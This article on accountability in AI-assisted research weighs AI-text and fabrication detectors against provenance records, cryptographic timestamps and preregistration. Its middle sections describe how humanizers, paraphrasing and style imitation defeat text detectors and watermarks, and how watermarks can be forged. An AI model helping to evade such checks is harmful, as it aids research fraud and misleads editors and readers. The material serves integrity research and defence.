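# Provenance and preregistration instead of detection: accountability for AI-assisted research

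## What detection and process evidence each try to establish

Detection and process evidence are two ways of checking that a piece of research is what its authors say it is. Detection means judging from a finished text, image or dataset whether a machine made it or a person faked it. Process evidence is the records researchers make as they work, such as a dated study plan, the unaltered output of an instrument or a log of every analysis, which let other people check how a result came about. Journals, funders and universities have relied mostly on detection since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made generative AI (software that produces text, images or data on request) widely available. Machine-made material has since become much harder to distinguish from genuine material, and some publishers and scholars of research integrity now argue for relying mainly on process evidence.

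### How a paper earns trust

A research paper usually starts as a manuscript that its authors send to a journal. An editor reads it and may turn it down at once, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it for peer review, in which a few researchers from the same field, normally unpaid, judge whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow. Many authors also post the manuscript on a preprint server, a website that publishes papers before or without peer review. On arXiv, the largest preprint server, volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject category, but they do not review it.

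Authorship provides much of the remaining accountability, because people who put their names on a paper answer for it. arXiv's rules make each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, however it was produced, and prohibit listing an AI language tool as an author. If serious faults are found after publication, the journal can retract the paper, publicly declaring that readers should no longer rely on it.

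Reviewers normally see a paper's prose, tables and figures but none of the raw data, and they trust that the experiment happened. This is partly for lack of time, but editors have also defended it on principle. In 1983 Arnold Relman, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, faced the case of John Darsee, a Harvard cardiologist who had invented data for many publications, two of them in Relman's journal. As the bioethics scholar Kayte Spector-Bagdady recounts in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (2025), Relman held that editors had to assume honesty and that asking authors for primary data "would probably poison the air". A year earlier, a committee of American medical colleges had said the main deterrent to fraud was "the overwhelming probability that fraudulent data will be detected" soon after publication. Both positions depend on other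 scientists being able to notice when something is wrong.

### Five problems

Debates about AI in research often run together five problems that have different causes and call for different remedies.

Undisclosed AI writing is prose that an AI system drafted and that the authors did not declare where a journal's rules required it. The research itself may be good. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three recent requests to review papers that Kevin Munger, a political scientist, judged to be largely or substantially machine-written. All three journals required disclosure, the authors had disclosed nothing or too little, and the editors declined to act. Munger identified the AI writing by its style, a judgment that is hard to check. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) reports an analysis of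 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only about 0.1% declared any use of AI. The sample includes papers whose authors used no AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many authors hide their use, but it is far too low to match how common the tools have become.

Fabrication means inventing data, images or results. In 2020 a research team reported in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* on drugs and deaths among COVID-19 patients, supposedly using records from 671 hospitals on six continents. The World Health Organization paused clinical trials because the team reported that the drug hydroxychloroquine raised the death rate. When other researchers asked questions, the lead authors admitted that they had never accessed the data, which turned out to be invented. Spector-Bagdady worries that such questions would no longer expose the fraud. In 2023 Taloni and colleagues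 showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could fabricate a dataset favouring one type of eye surgery over another that looked authentic to experts.

Selective reporting means running many analyses or studies and publishing only those that gave the wanted result. One form is p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps adjusting an analysis until the result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a team tests a drug against ten symptoms and writes a paper about only the one that improved, every number in the paper is real, but a reviewer who has only the manuscript can't see the other nine results.

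Unnoticed errors are mistakes that a paper's authors did not catch. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the biologist David Baltimore and colleagues published a paper in *Cell* that a junior researcher, Margot O'Toole, soon challenged. Investigators found Imanishi-Kari's records "disparate, unorganized, and scattered around her laboratory". The authors retracted the paper in 1991 because of errors caused by poor record-keeping, and the authorities eventually cleared the researchers of misconduct. AI tools add new kinds of error. Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription program, has inserted invented medical treatments into transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. Language models also produce references to papers that do not exist, and a hurried author may well leave them in.

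The fifth problem is mass-produced papers that are correct but worthless ("mass-produced papers" from here on). Mark Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, gives the example of someone who has a chatbot write a new theory of gravity, cannot judge the mathematics, and posts it for physicists to assess. The author can generate twenty more before anyone has finished assessing the first. This harms other people by giving them extra work, even if every paper turns out to be free of mistakes. Hahnel also gives an argument for publishing more. If output grows from 1,000 papers with 100 useful ones to 100,000 papers with 1,000 useful ones, the useful share drops from 10% to 1%, but the amount of useful work grows tenfold. However, readers then have to go through an average of 100 papers to find a useful one, instead of 10.

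These problems overlap. A paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless papers and sells authorship on them, may engage in both fabrication and mass production. But a tool that recognises machine-made prose directly addresses only undisclosed AI writing. A fraudster can write up invented data without AI, and an honest researcher who writes poor English can have a chatbot rewrite an account of a careful experiment. American rules on federally funded health research count fabrication as misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. An investigator therefore has to work out the researcher's state of mind as well as what is wrong with the data.

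### Rising submissions

All of this adds work to a peer review system that was already short of reviewers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ScholarOne, which many journals use to receive manuscripts, has more than doubled its invitations to review since 2018, while the share that reviewers accept has fallen from 43% to 22%. The number of agreed reviews is therefore about the same as in 2018.

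*The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that journals on the platform received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier. Josh Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne, shows in *Is Growth Always Good News* that this rise was 81% at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 submissions a quarter and 20% at those receiving more than 1,500. Editors issued 2.49 desk rejections for each acceptance in 2025, up from 1.69 in 2022. Dahl notes that the pattern is consistent with both a wave of low-effort AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them and honest growth in places where researchers look for accessible journals.

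The management journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran the abstracts through a commercial AI-text detector and attributed nearly all of the growth to heavily machine-written papers. They report only trends across thousands of texts because they do not trust any such tool on an individual text. Editors rejected most of the heavily machine-written papers, many at the first screening, but someone still had to read them. The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions this year, according to Belshaw's *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* (2026).

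The surge in papers is not universal, even where AI use is heavy. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) collected figures from economics and finance conferences and from journal editors, and found a "less dramatic story". Yet a quarter to a half of economics working papers now show signs of AI writing.

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which brought its staff and moderators almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Kat Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two new papers per calendar month, a limit Boboris calls a "stopgap". Moderators used to be able to restrict the few people who submitted far more papers than one person could normally write, but with AI tools nobody is sure how many that is. Papers that the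 moderators reject count towards the limit, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on the social network Mathstodon, but papers that a co-author submits do not. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit. In October arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though one month is little evidence of the limit's effect.

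The limit differs from detection and process evidence because arXiv can apply it without knowing who or what wrote a paper, or whether the paper is true. That makes it easy to enforce, but a careful, prolific author meets the same barrier as a careless one. arXiv also judges content, and bans authors for one year if they leave unchecked AI output in their papers. The experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that anyone could police this rule at scale.

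### From spotting fakes to showing authenticity

Publishers have responded mainly by improving their screening, with dedicated integrity teams, software that flags suspect manuscripts, and shared databases. In *Trust and Integrity*, a talk at a forum of the non-profit CHORUS, Joris van Rossum argued that generative AI makes every kind of research object easy to fabricate, and that detection will probably remain "very challenging and often insufficient". Van Rossum works for STM, an association whose members publish about 60% of all English-language research papers. The talk recommended that publishers go "beyond the manuscript" and ask for evidence that the work is genuine, as well as looking for signs that something is wrong. STM is preparing a pilot in which researchers deposit signed images that editors can compare with the published figures.

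The proposal shifts the burden from the checker to the author. With detection, a paper that raises no alarm goes through, so the defence weakens as fakes improve. Once a journal expects authors to supply process evidence, a missing record is a reason to ask questions, however convincing the paper looks. This means extra work for the great majority of authors, who are honest. Much of that work falls outside publishers' offices, and van Rossum accepts that the whole research system would have to change. Van Rossum also promises a little too much in speaking of solutions that "demonstrate the validity" of research, because a genuine image can come from a badly designed experiment and a well-documented study can still be pointless.

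Spector-Bagdady reaches a similar conclusion from law. In an American malpractice case, a patient has to show that careless treatment caused an injury. The rules on research with human subjects apply in advance, so a researcher who skips a required consent procedure has broken them even if no participant comes to harm. Research misconduct, like malpractice, is judged after the fact, and investigators have to establish that the data are false and usually that the researcher was at least reckless. Spector-Bagdady expects generative AI to undermine this approach, because tools that invent facts and copy text will make unintentional falsehood more common, and easy fabrication will make deliberate fraud harder to prove. The article proposes setting standards in advance and holding researchers to them, whether or not anyone can show that the results are false. Revised federal rules, in force since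 1 January 2026, may help, because they define a research community's "accepted practices" by its professional codes and norms, and a community could write such standards into its codes.

How well this works depends on which standard a community picks. Spector-Bagdady's example is a duty to disclose that AI helped make a figure. Punishing a breach requires finding out that AI was involved, and if only the finished figure is available, that requires detection. Munger's three journals had such a disclosure rule. Gartenberg and colleagues add that disclosure does nothing about volume. A duty to deposit a study plan or data file is easier to enforce because an editor can check whether it is there.

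### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

One objection to process evidence is that someone who can invent a dataset can also invent the notebook that goes with it. Records made up afterwards are no more trustworthy than the paper they support, so process evidence needs a way to lock records when they are made. Cryptography provides three tools for this.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Anyone who runs the same public formula on the same file gets the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Under the common formula SHA-256, the 64-character hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The formula is designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

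A digital signature is a code that shows which key holder signed a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer's software computes the signature from the file's hash and a secret key, a long number that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the file.

A trusted timestamp is an outside service's signed statement that a file with a given hash existed by a given time. The researcher sends only the hash, so the data stay private. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the statement.

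Suppose a doctoral student weighs forty mice on 3 March, saves the weights in a spreadsheet, signs it, and gets a timestamp for its hash that evening. In September a reviewer asks for the spreadsheet, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the timestamp. If they match, the student had these weights in March. If the student changed one mouse from 21.4 to 24.1 grams in July to get the result they wanted, the hashes differ. The reviewer knows this is not the March file, but not which cell changed or why.

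The timestamp proves only that the file existed by that evening. The student could have made up all forty weights, and every check would still pass. The signature would confirm only that the student's key signed the made-up data. Nor does a timestamp show that nothing existed earlier. The student may have weighed three batches of mice in February and stamped only the one that suited the hypothesis, or stamped all three and handed over one. Similarly, a timestamp on a study plan shows the date by which the researcher had written it, but not whether the researcher had already looked at the data.

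## How detectors work and where they fail

Every detector depends on a trace that AI tools or fraudsters tend to leave in finished work, such as unusually predictable wording, a repeated patch of pixels or a reference to a nonexistent paper. Anyone who can remove the trace can get past the detector. Some traces are much harder to remove than others, and some are much stronger evidence.

### Text detectors

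A text detector scores a passage and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly flag a passage a person wrote (a false alarm) or fail to flag a machine-written one (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Many detectors measure how predictable the wording is. Language models build text from words that are likely to come next, so a second language model will usually assign machine-written text a high probability. People choose unlikely words more often. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, also makes many slightly reworded copies of the passage and compares their probability with the original's. Rewording tends to make machine-written text less probable, because the original wording was already very probable, while human text can become more or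 less probable. The other main approach is to train a classifier, a neural network that learns to tell the two apart from a large collection of human and machine examples.

The best commercial tools have become very good at recognising unedited machine prose. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The human material was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms, and Originality.ai raised 19, of which 16 were on fiction. When three leading AI models wrote from a short prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", no detector missed more than 2 of the 297 passages. (No false alarms in 495 passages doesn't prove a rate of zero. A detector that wrongly flags one passage in 200 would get through such a test without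 a mistake about one time in twelve.)

The detectors did worse when Epoch showed the models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram then missed 10% of the machine-written passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing the three missed between 24% and 29%, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini had written. Imitating a style this way takes only some sample pages and no special software, and most researchers have plenty of their own writing to use.

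Companies also sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had an AI model rewrite each abstract in several ways, from polishing the existing text to writing a new abstract from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished ones, depending on the period, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. After the rewritten abstracts went through the humanizer, each detector flagged at most 4% of them. An author who only has a chatbot improve the English therefore runs a much greater risk of being flagged than one who has a machine write everything and then uses a humanizer. The polishing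 prompt asked for at least some rewording, so pure grammar correction would probably be flagged less often. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still meant the same thing.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Since it had flagged none of the older abstracts in either field, many of these flags probably reflect AI use, but nobody knows how the newer abstracts were written.

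Whether detectors are unfair to people who write in a second language depends heavily on the detector. Researchers reported in 2023 that the tools of the time often misclassified essays by non-native speakers as machine text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native authors, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. For documents from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly contain no chatbot prose, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.0% to 100%, depending on the detector. A classifier that OpenAI released for its early model GPT-2 wrongly flagged 93% of them. Editing raised the false-alarm rate from 25% to 32% with one detector and lowered it from 17% to 8% with another.

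Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors and had no native speakers for comparison, and one of them works for the editing firm that supplied the documents. Their results are a strong warning about free tools, some of which flag nearly everything at their default settings. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found a similar gap between tools on other kinds of text, including news, reviews and CVs. Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source tools misjudged up to 78% of human writing. Neither study settles how accurately the best commercial tools judge scientific writing by non-native speakers.

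Many journals and conferences allow authors or reviewers to polish their prose with AI but not to have AI write it, so a detector has to tell the two apart. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested popular detectors on more than 50,000 peer reviews and found that they classified a "non-trivial fraction" of the polished reviews as fully machine-written. *SnapJudge* (2026), a newer detector for mathematical papers, did better on another set of reviews, flagging at least 90% of those a model had written and at most 3% of those a model had polished. Detectors that measure how predictable a text is can make the opposite error. In a benchmark from *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), two of them caught 91–94% of directly generated text at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Whether those low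 figures are a failure depends on whether the journal allows such rewriting. If a researcher gives a chatbot detailed notes on an original idea and has it write every sentence, no analysis of the wording will show whose idea it was.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a trace that an AI developer adds on purpose. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023) describes a common design for text. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and then makes green words more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If the lists are equally long, a person who doesn't know them will use about 150 green words in a 300-word passage, and will almost never use 200 by chance. Google's SynthID, which marks text from the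 company's Gemini models, also uses a secret key to bias word choice, but by a different procedure.

Unlike predictable wording, a watermark remains detectable as models get better at writing like people. But paraphrasing the text with a second, unwatermarked model can remove it, because that model chooses its own words. When Sadasivan and colleagues had a model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked news passages, the share that the watermark detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases kept the original content well. A fraudster can also use a model whose developer adds no watermark.

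An attacker can also forge a watermark by sending the model many requests to work out which words it favours, then writing a text that the detector attributes to the model. Sadasivan and colleagues were mainly worried about the reputation of AI companies, but the same method could incriminate an honest author.

### The limit on any detector

Even if today's detectors fail, someone might build a better one, so Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit that holds for every possible detector, using two quantities.

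AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a standard measure of detector performance. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of text differ. For any set of possible texts, such as all passages that contain the word "delve", a machine text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to the set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all such sets. It is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

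The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of machine texts it flags can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by TV at most. Averaging this ceiling over all possible false-alarm rates, and remembering that no detector can catch more than 100%, gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector could then catch more than 21% of the machine texts. For a journal to catch 90% at that false-alarm rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

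The formula gives no value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV shrinks as models improve, and their estimates did fall as versions of GPT-2 got larger. But they had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Recent tests give a better idea, because TV must be at least as large as the difference between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. In Epoch's test, Pangram caught 75% of the scientific passages that imitated an author's style and flagged none of the human ones, which suggests a TV of roughly 0.75 or more for such passages. AI prose was still a long way from indistinguishable in mid-2026. Two particular products fail on humanized text, but that doesn't show that every possible detector would.

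Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit is too pessimistic because it applies to a single sample. As long as TV is above zero, a detector that sees enough samples from the same source can be as accurate as anyone likes. A longer text helps in the same way. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of machine-written sentences and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. For one sentence, TV is 0.2 and a detector does little better than guessing. In a text of 100 independent sentences, a machine will use the phrase about 60 times and a person about 40 times, so a detector that flags any text with more than 50 uses will be wrong less than 3% of the time, whether a machine or a person wrote the text.

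The number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV². If a humanizer brought the machine's rate down from 60% to 42%, TV would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 and the detector would need about a hundred times as many sentences, or 10,000 in this example. Few papers are anywhere near that long. The argument also assumes that all the samples come from one source. That is reasonable for Chakraborty and colleagues' example, a social media account that posts all day. But a journal usually has one manuscript, and its authors may have written the methods themselves and had a chatbot write the introduction.

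### False alarms at scale

The probability that a flagged manuscript is fabricated depends on how common fabrication is as well as on the detector. Suppose 500 of 10,000 manuscripts (5%) are fabricated and a detector catches 90% of them, or 450. If it also flags 1% of the 9,500 genuine manuscripts, there are 95 false flags, and about five in six flags are correct. If it flags 5% of the genuine manuscripts, there are 475 false flags, and more than half of the flagged manuscripts are genuine.

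Fakes may well make up less than 5% of manuscripts at a good journal. If they make up 1%, even the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate produces 90 correct flags and 99 false ones per 10,000 manuscripts. Someone has to investigate every flag, and a detector's score gives an honest author very little to argue against. Original data would be a much better answer to a suspicion of fabrication, if the author still has them.

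### Duplicated and generated images

Software that screens for duplicated images compares the pixels of a figure with other parts of the same manuscript and with a database of published images to find matching areas. Paper mills often reuse old pictures, and honest researchers sometimes paste in the wrong file.

The American Society for Microbiology tried one such program, Imagetwin, at all 15 of its journals between March 2023 and March 2024. In *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report that the journals screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts and found image problems in 410. Of these, 248 involved duplication. In most of the others, authors had joined parts of different images without saying so. Staff confirmed every match by eye and then subtracted one image from the other in Photoshop, which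 leaves solid black if the two are identical.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report a duplication rate of 3.9%, or 248 of 6,416 accepted manuscripts. Among the 2,627 manuscripts they screened, the rate was 9.4%. They conclude that duplication has not become more common because 3.9% is close to the 3.8% that a well-known study found in 2016, so this conclusion depends on using the larger denominator.

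Most of the duplications were accidents. Authors had left in placeholder images or mislabelled folders, and they could usually supply the right picture. In six cases the journals withdrew their acceptance because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or could not produce the original data. The journals therefore needed the authors' own records to resolve what the software had flagged. Cases took about 14 emails on average and the hardest took 42, which gives some idea of the work hundreds of false flags would create.

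During the pilot, Imagetwin found problems only in photographic images such as microscope pictures, and it could not check graphs or drawings. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* notes that scanning a whole PDF and scanning one of its figures at high resolution can give different results. A much bigger difficulty is that a fraudster can now generate a new picture for every figure, which leaves no duplicate to find. Software for detecting AI-made images has to look for traces of the generator instead, and Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the current tools "lack robustness and consistent reliability".

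### Invented references

A reference to a nonexistent paper is much stronger evidence than a suspicious style, because anyone can check it. Software looks up each reference's title, authors and identifier in databases of published work and reports any references it cannot find.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the largest such audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of four databases, including Google Scholar, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and during the opening seven weeks of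 2026 it reached one in 277. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold. The twelvefold rise often cited in news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

The invented references were hard to spot by eye because they fitted the paper's topic and named real researchers in the field. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were invented. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of its findings may be wrong. The audit also could not establish whether chatbots, paper mills or something else caused the rise.

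The true numbers are probably much higher. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, and Practical Neurology points out that Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many invented references they missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, used a different method and covers arXiv, two other preprint servers and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two studies. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 147,000 invented references appeared in the four collections in 2025. The rate was 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists. Topaz and colleagues' figures for the end of 2025 imply a rate of roughly 0.013%, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for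 PubMed Central. Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

Invented references also appear in computer science papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conference series in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Peer reviewers are unlikely to notice them. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 researchers, and about 77% of those who review papers said they do not check references thoroughly.

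Invented references can also reveal AI use, but they are easy to eliminate. Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models for references and found that between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model. Newer research tools search a database first and insert the references with ordinary code, so they cite papers that exist. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from such tools and found that they almost never invent one. The tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and someone has to read the paper to find that out.

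### Invented tables

Invented results are more serious than invented references, and researchers have looked for traces of them in the numbers. Some checks are simple arithmetic. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.48 is impossible. The GRIM test, which two psychologists published in 2017, is based on this idea. Other statistical tests check individual patients' records for odd patterns, but they need the raw data.

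Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, developed a method for spotting whole tables that a language model has made up. It uses a language model to calculate how predictable a table's labels and digits are, then checks for a mismatch between the two. A model can easily imitate the title, headings and row labels of a typical results table, because its training data contains thousands of such tables. The numbers in a real table are harder to imitate because they come from measurements. The method also checks for excessive neatness, since made-up tables repeat values more often and their columns more often rise or fall steadily.

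For the main test, Huang and colleagues collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on language technology and had OpenAI's GPT-4o fabricate 976 more on similar topics. TAB-AUDIT reached an AUROC of 0.987 on held-out papers from this collection, but only 0.883 on a mix of 203 human papers and 197 fabrications by a later model, GPT-5.2. AUROC understates this drop because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no journal would accept. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, TAB-AUDIT caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o fabrications and only 21.8% of those by GPT-5.2.

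In the earlier example of 10,000 manuscripts, this would mean 109 correct flags and about 510 false ones. Huang and colleagues present TAB-AUDIT as a way to choose papers for closer inspection and say that a high score alone is not evidence of misconduct. People may not do much better, though the evidence comes from only three doctoral students, who scored an AUROC of 0.66 when they tried to tell 25 real tables from 25 made-up ones.

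The fabrications in this study were also fairly crude, because the model wrote the numbers straight into the table. A fraudster could instead have a model simulate a whole dataset, as GPT-4 did for the fake eye-surgery trial, and calculate the table from it, so that the averages and percentages fit together as they do in a genuine study. A single changed figure in an otherwise real table would be even harder to spot, because TAB-AUDIT takes the median over all the tables in a paper.

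### Catching carelessness

Detection still does well at catching authors who have not read their own papers. arXiv's one-year ban, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich announced in May 2026, applies only if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model produced. Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media quotes, include invented references, a chatbot's offer to make further changes to a summary, and a note saying that the data in a table are only illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers.

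A well-edited paper that a chatbot wrote from beginning to end does not meet this standard. The Next Web points out that arXiv can therefore enforce the rule without deciding who wrote a text. arXiv uses software to pick out suspicious papers, and readers can report others, but a person has to find the evidence and the chair of the relevant subject section must confirm it. Authors can appeal. A false flag could ruin an honest author's reputation in the example above, but under arXiv's procedure it takes up some of a moderator's time.

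After the ban, authors must have their work accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before they can post it on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv applies this condition in some cases and usually lifts it after three such papers. All co-authors normally share the responsibility, but arXiv leaves it to collaborations of thousands of people to find and discipline the member at fault.

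Dietterich argues that if authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Some evidence supports this, since arXiv's moderators, who don't routinely check references, already reject a disproportionate share of papers with invented ones, presumably because those papers have other faults. But about nine in ten of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two invented references, and some of those papers may report sound experiments. The ban is a penalty for negligence, which arXiv can prove, and doesn't establish whether the results are right.

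Enforcement is the weak point. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past arXiv's moderators. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that judging thousands of cases a year and hearing the appeals would be onerous, and that careless authors will have little reason to change if arXiv pursues only a few. Sigurðsson worries that detection tools go out of date quickly, as AI improves and authors react to arXiv's measures. Careless authors may not need to react, because a writing tool that looks up its references and deletes its own comments will remove these errors for them.

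### Where a text came from and whether it is true

A more basic objection to detecting AI text is that even a perfect detector wouldn't tell an editor whether a paper's results are right. It would flag a careful experiment that a chatbot wrote up, but pass the 2020 COVID-19 papers that used invented hospital records, because they predate ChatGPT.

Signs of machine writing can still be a useful hint that a paper is weak. Editors at *Organization Science* rejected most of the heavily machine-written papers they received, so a journal might use a detector to decide which submissions to look at first. The hint becomes less reliable as more good researchers write with AI. *SnapJudge* classified up to 31.1% of passages from recent arXiv papers as AI-generated, depending on the month. Even if all those classifications are correct, they don't show which papers are sound.

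TAB-AUDIT is more relevant to accountability than detectors of machine prose, because it looks for invented results. But Huang and colleagues compared human papers with AI fabrications, so nobody knows how it would score results from a real experiment that an AI system ran. Selective reporting is even harder to detect, because the omitted results are not in the manuscript.

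## Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration helps prevent selective reporting. Researchers deposit a dated, unchangeable study plan before they see the data, so that others can compare what they planned with what they reported. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides, before the results exist, whether to publish the study. Neither method depends on detecting AI-generated text.

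### How a preregistration works

Suppose a team tests an ineffective drug against ten symptoms, using the usual threshold, which gives a false positive 5% of the time, for each one. There is a 40% chance that at least one symptom will seem to improve (assuming the ten vary independently). The team can then write the paper as though that symptom had been the target from the start.

To preregister the trial, the team writes down its hypothesis, for example that the drug reduces headaches, before enrolling anyone. The plan also names the main outcome and how the team will measure it (headache days in the eighth week), the number of patients, the rules for excluding patients, the statistical test, and the result that would count as support. Each detail removes a choice that the team could otherwise make after looking at the data. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher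 Mariusz Maziarz describes a 2011 simulation of such choices, in which researchers could switch between two outcome measures, add participants, adjust for gender or drop one of three experimental groups. Combining these options raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to more than 60%.

The team then uploads the plan to a registry, which records the date and keeps the original version. AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework are two general registries. The Open Science Framework hosts more than 100,000 public registrations, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). Medical trials go to specialised registries such as the American government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Most general registries accept a plan without judging its quality.

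To check the published paper, a reader confirms that the registration predates data collection and compares the two documents item by item. If the plan was about headaches and the paper is about fatigue, the fatigue result may still be real, but the reader should treat it as a new idea that needs its own test. A registry also shows which registered studies never led to a paper.

### How a Registered Report works

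Even with preregistration, if the headaches don't improve, the researchers have spent a year on a result that journals may not want. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. The team might abandon the paper, or emphasize one of the other nine symptoms and hope that nobody checks the registration.

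In a Registered Report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before the results are known. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. At Stage 1, researchers submit an introduction, their hypotheses, their methods and an analysis plan. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study can answer it, and they can ask for changes before the study is run. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished paper whatever the results.

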